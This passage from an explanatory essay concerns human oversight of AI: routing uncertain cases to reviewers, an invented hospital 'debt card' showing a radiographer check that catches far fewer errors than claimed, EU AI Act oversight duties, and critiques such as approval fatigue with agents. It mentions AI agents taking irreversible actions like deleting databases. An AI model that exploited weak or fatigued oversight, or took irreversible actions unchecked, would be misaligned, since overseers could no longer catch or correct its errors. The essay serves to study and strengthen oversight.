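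An employer would need stronger evidence before giving up a third of the time AI saves, especially if patients are worse off on the days without it. One day a month without AI, or about 5% of working time, is easier to justify. It might preserve little skill, but it would show whether staff can still handle the normal volume of work.

### Sending people the cases the AI finds hard

If people review only the cases the AI is uncertain about, they don't have to stay alert through thousands of correct answers. Suppose an AI processes 1,000 cases. It makes 5 errors in the 900 cases it is confident about and 20 in the 100 it is uncertain about. A reviewer who checks only the uncertain cases and catches 80% of the errors in them finds 16. Nine errors get through, 4 that the reviewer missed and 5 in the cases nobody checked.

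Checking all 1,000 cases would let through only 5 errors if the reviewer still caught 80%. But it would take ten times as many checks as reviewing only the 100 uncertain cases, and would let through more errors if the larger workload cut the catch rate below 64%. Reviewing only the uncertain cases also lowers the pay needed to motivate reviewers. By the formula above, the minimum pay per correct item is $100 if they check everything and $12.50 if they check only the uncertain cases, where one answer in five is wrong.

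Experiments support this measure. MIT IDE's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) describes disappointing results when Moehring and his colleagues gave AI to fact-checkers and radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues found that people reduced their effort when the AI was confident. The best policy they identified lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and sends people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost no benefit beyond that of dividing the cases.

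When people review only the cases the AI is unsure about, nobody checks for confident errors. If conditions change and the AI gets 50 of its 900 confident cases wrong instead of 5, the reviewer sees no difference. The Waymos that entered closed freeway lanes may have failed in this way. Organizations that direct review to uncertain cases therefore also need to check a random sample of the confident ones.

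The decision to involve a person can also depend on whether an action can be undone, not just on confidence. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes stricter controls for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, than for drafting an email. It also proposes that organizations establish how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. These proposals are untested, but Waymo's blackout shows why the number of agents per expert matters.

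### A debt card for a hospital

Some organizations will find a gap they cannot close immediately. Wallich and Douglas propose a "debt card" for each entry in their register of safety debt. They also propose a test of containment, which requires that harm take longer to occur than detection and response combined. If it doesn't, the safeguard can at best limit the damage.

A hypothetical hospital takes 200 emergency head scans a day. An AI puts scans with signs of bleeding at the front of the queue, and doctors read the rest within four hours. The hospital tells its regulator that radiographers look at every scan the AI does not flag within 15 minutes and find 80% of the bleeds the AI missed. To test this, the hospital slips 50 old scans with missed bleeds into the queue, and the radiographers find 20. A card for this gap might contain the following (all figures are invented).

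| Entry | Hospital's answer |
|---|---|
| Safety claim | Radiographers find 80% of the bleeds that the AI misses |
| Evidence | They found 20 of 50 in a test, or 40% |
| Principal | 240 hours to retrain 12 radiographers |
| Interest | 80 more hours each year, as two experienced people leave and their replacements need longer training |
| Exposure | The AI misses 180 bleeds a year, so about 108 patients wait for a doctor instead of 36 |
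| Time until lasting harm | 60 minutes |
| Detection and response if a radiographer finds the bleed | 15 + 30 = 45 minutes |
| Detection and response if not | Up to 240 + 30 = 270 minutes |
| Owner | Head of radiology |
| Temporary measure | A doctor reads every unflagged scan within 20 minutes until the radiographers pass a new test |

The hospital passes the containment test with 15 minutes to spare when a radiographer finds a patient's bleed, but can fail it by three and a half hours when nobody does. A manager who knew only the official procedure would enter 45 minutes and conclude the system was safe. With the temporary measure, detection and response take at most 50 minutes, provided the doctors recognize the bleeds.

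Closing the gap looks inexpensive compared with the harm, and a card should make such comparisons easy. But the hospital fills in its own card and has reasons to be optimistic. The exposure also depends on the AI's error rate, which can change after the test. Without new measurements, the card would end up describing a safeguard that no longer works.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include much of the AI in medical devices and AI that banks use to judge people's creditworthiness, but not AI that detects fraud.

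Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard, override or stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

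Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or requires staff to practise without the AI.

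As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A bank or hospital should therefore check the current text of the Act for the dates that apply.

### Can a rule certify a useless check?

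Critics say that rules like these can make a dangerous system look safe. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that people often cannot do the oversight that policies require, and that the policies then lend legitimacy to flawed systems. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* summarizes research by Green and others as showing that oversight often becomes a procedure with little substance.

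Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the criticism to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Someone who uses an agent has to pursue their own goal while following a long stream of intermediate steps and approving actions. After many approval requests, people develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. They also take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its stated plan. Mitchell and colleagues argue that such prolonged oversight wears down the abilities it requires. They add that governance frameworks specify what overseers should be able to do, but rarely address whether people can realistically do it. The damage could spread if developers train new models on careless approvals.

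The radiographers in the invented hospital miss 60% of the bleeds they are supposed to find. They could still be trained, competent and authorized to override the AI, so the hospital might well appear to comply with Article 26.

Article 14 requires human oversight to be effective, so a regulator could argue that a check with a 40% catch rate falls short when the provider or hospital claims 80%. The law also gives somebody the authority to stop the system, which matters even if that person is a poor judge of individual cases. And a weak check is often better than none, since the radiographers still find 72 of the 180 missed bleeds each year. Mitchell and colleagues also want to keep people involved. They recommend interfaces that slow people down at important moments, training to recognize fatigue, rotation between tasks and measures to preserve skill.

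This reply convincingly defends the Act's wording. But a regulator can enforce the word "effective" only if somebody measures the effect, so the critics are right about any organization that documents its reviewers' training but never tests the reviewers.

### Requiring a reviewer or requiring a result

If a law only requires hospitals to have a reviewer, a hospital that checks carefully can submit the same paperwork as one that doesn't. A law could instead require that checking catch a measured share of the AI's errors. An inspector could verify that share, and the organization could choose whether to reach it through better training, fewer cases per reviewer or an automated check.

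However, a law requiring an 80% catch rate would forbid the improvement in the worked example at the start. There, the reviewer's catch rate fell from 80% to 20% after the AI improved, but fewer errors got through. Limiting only the number of errors that get through would allow that improvement, but it wouldn't prevent the risk of many more getting through if the AI got worse again. A better standard would limit both the number that get through now and the number that would get through if the AI's error rate rose to, say, five times its present level.

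Whoever chooses the planted errors can make the test easy, so an independent examiner should choose them, much as an examiner tests a pilot. Small organizations may have too few cases for a precise result, because measuring a catch rate near 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 planted errors. In some work, such as hiring, there may be no agreed right answer, which makes it unclear what would count as an error.

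Instead of setting a standard, legislators could make organizations pay for the harm their AI causes. De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, conclude from a theoretical model that holding the operator of an AI liable can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system. Liability is less likely to do so when victims never discover the error. A patient whose bleed went unnoticed for four hours may not know that a radiographer should have found it in 15 minutes.

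A reasonable first step would be to require organizations to measure and report their catch rate, without setting a minimum, starting with uses where errors cause serious and irreversible harm. Regulators would then have data for setting a standard. In the invented hospital example, the first measurement used 50 old scans.
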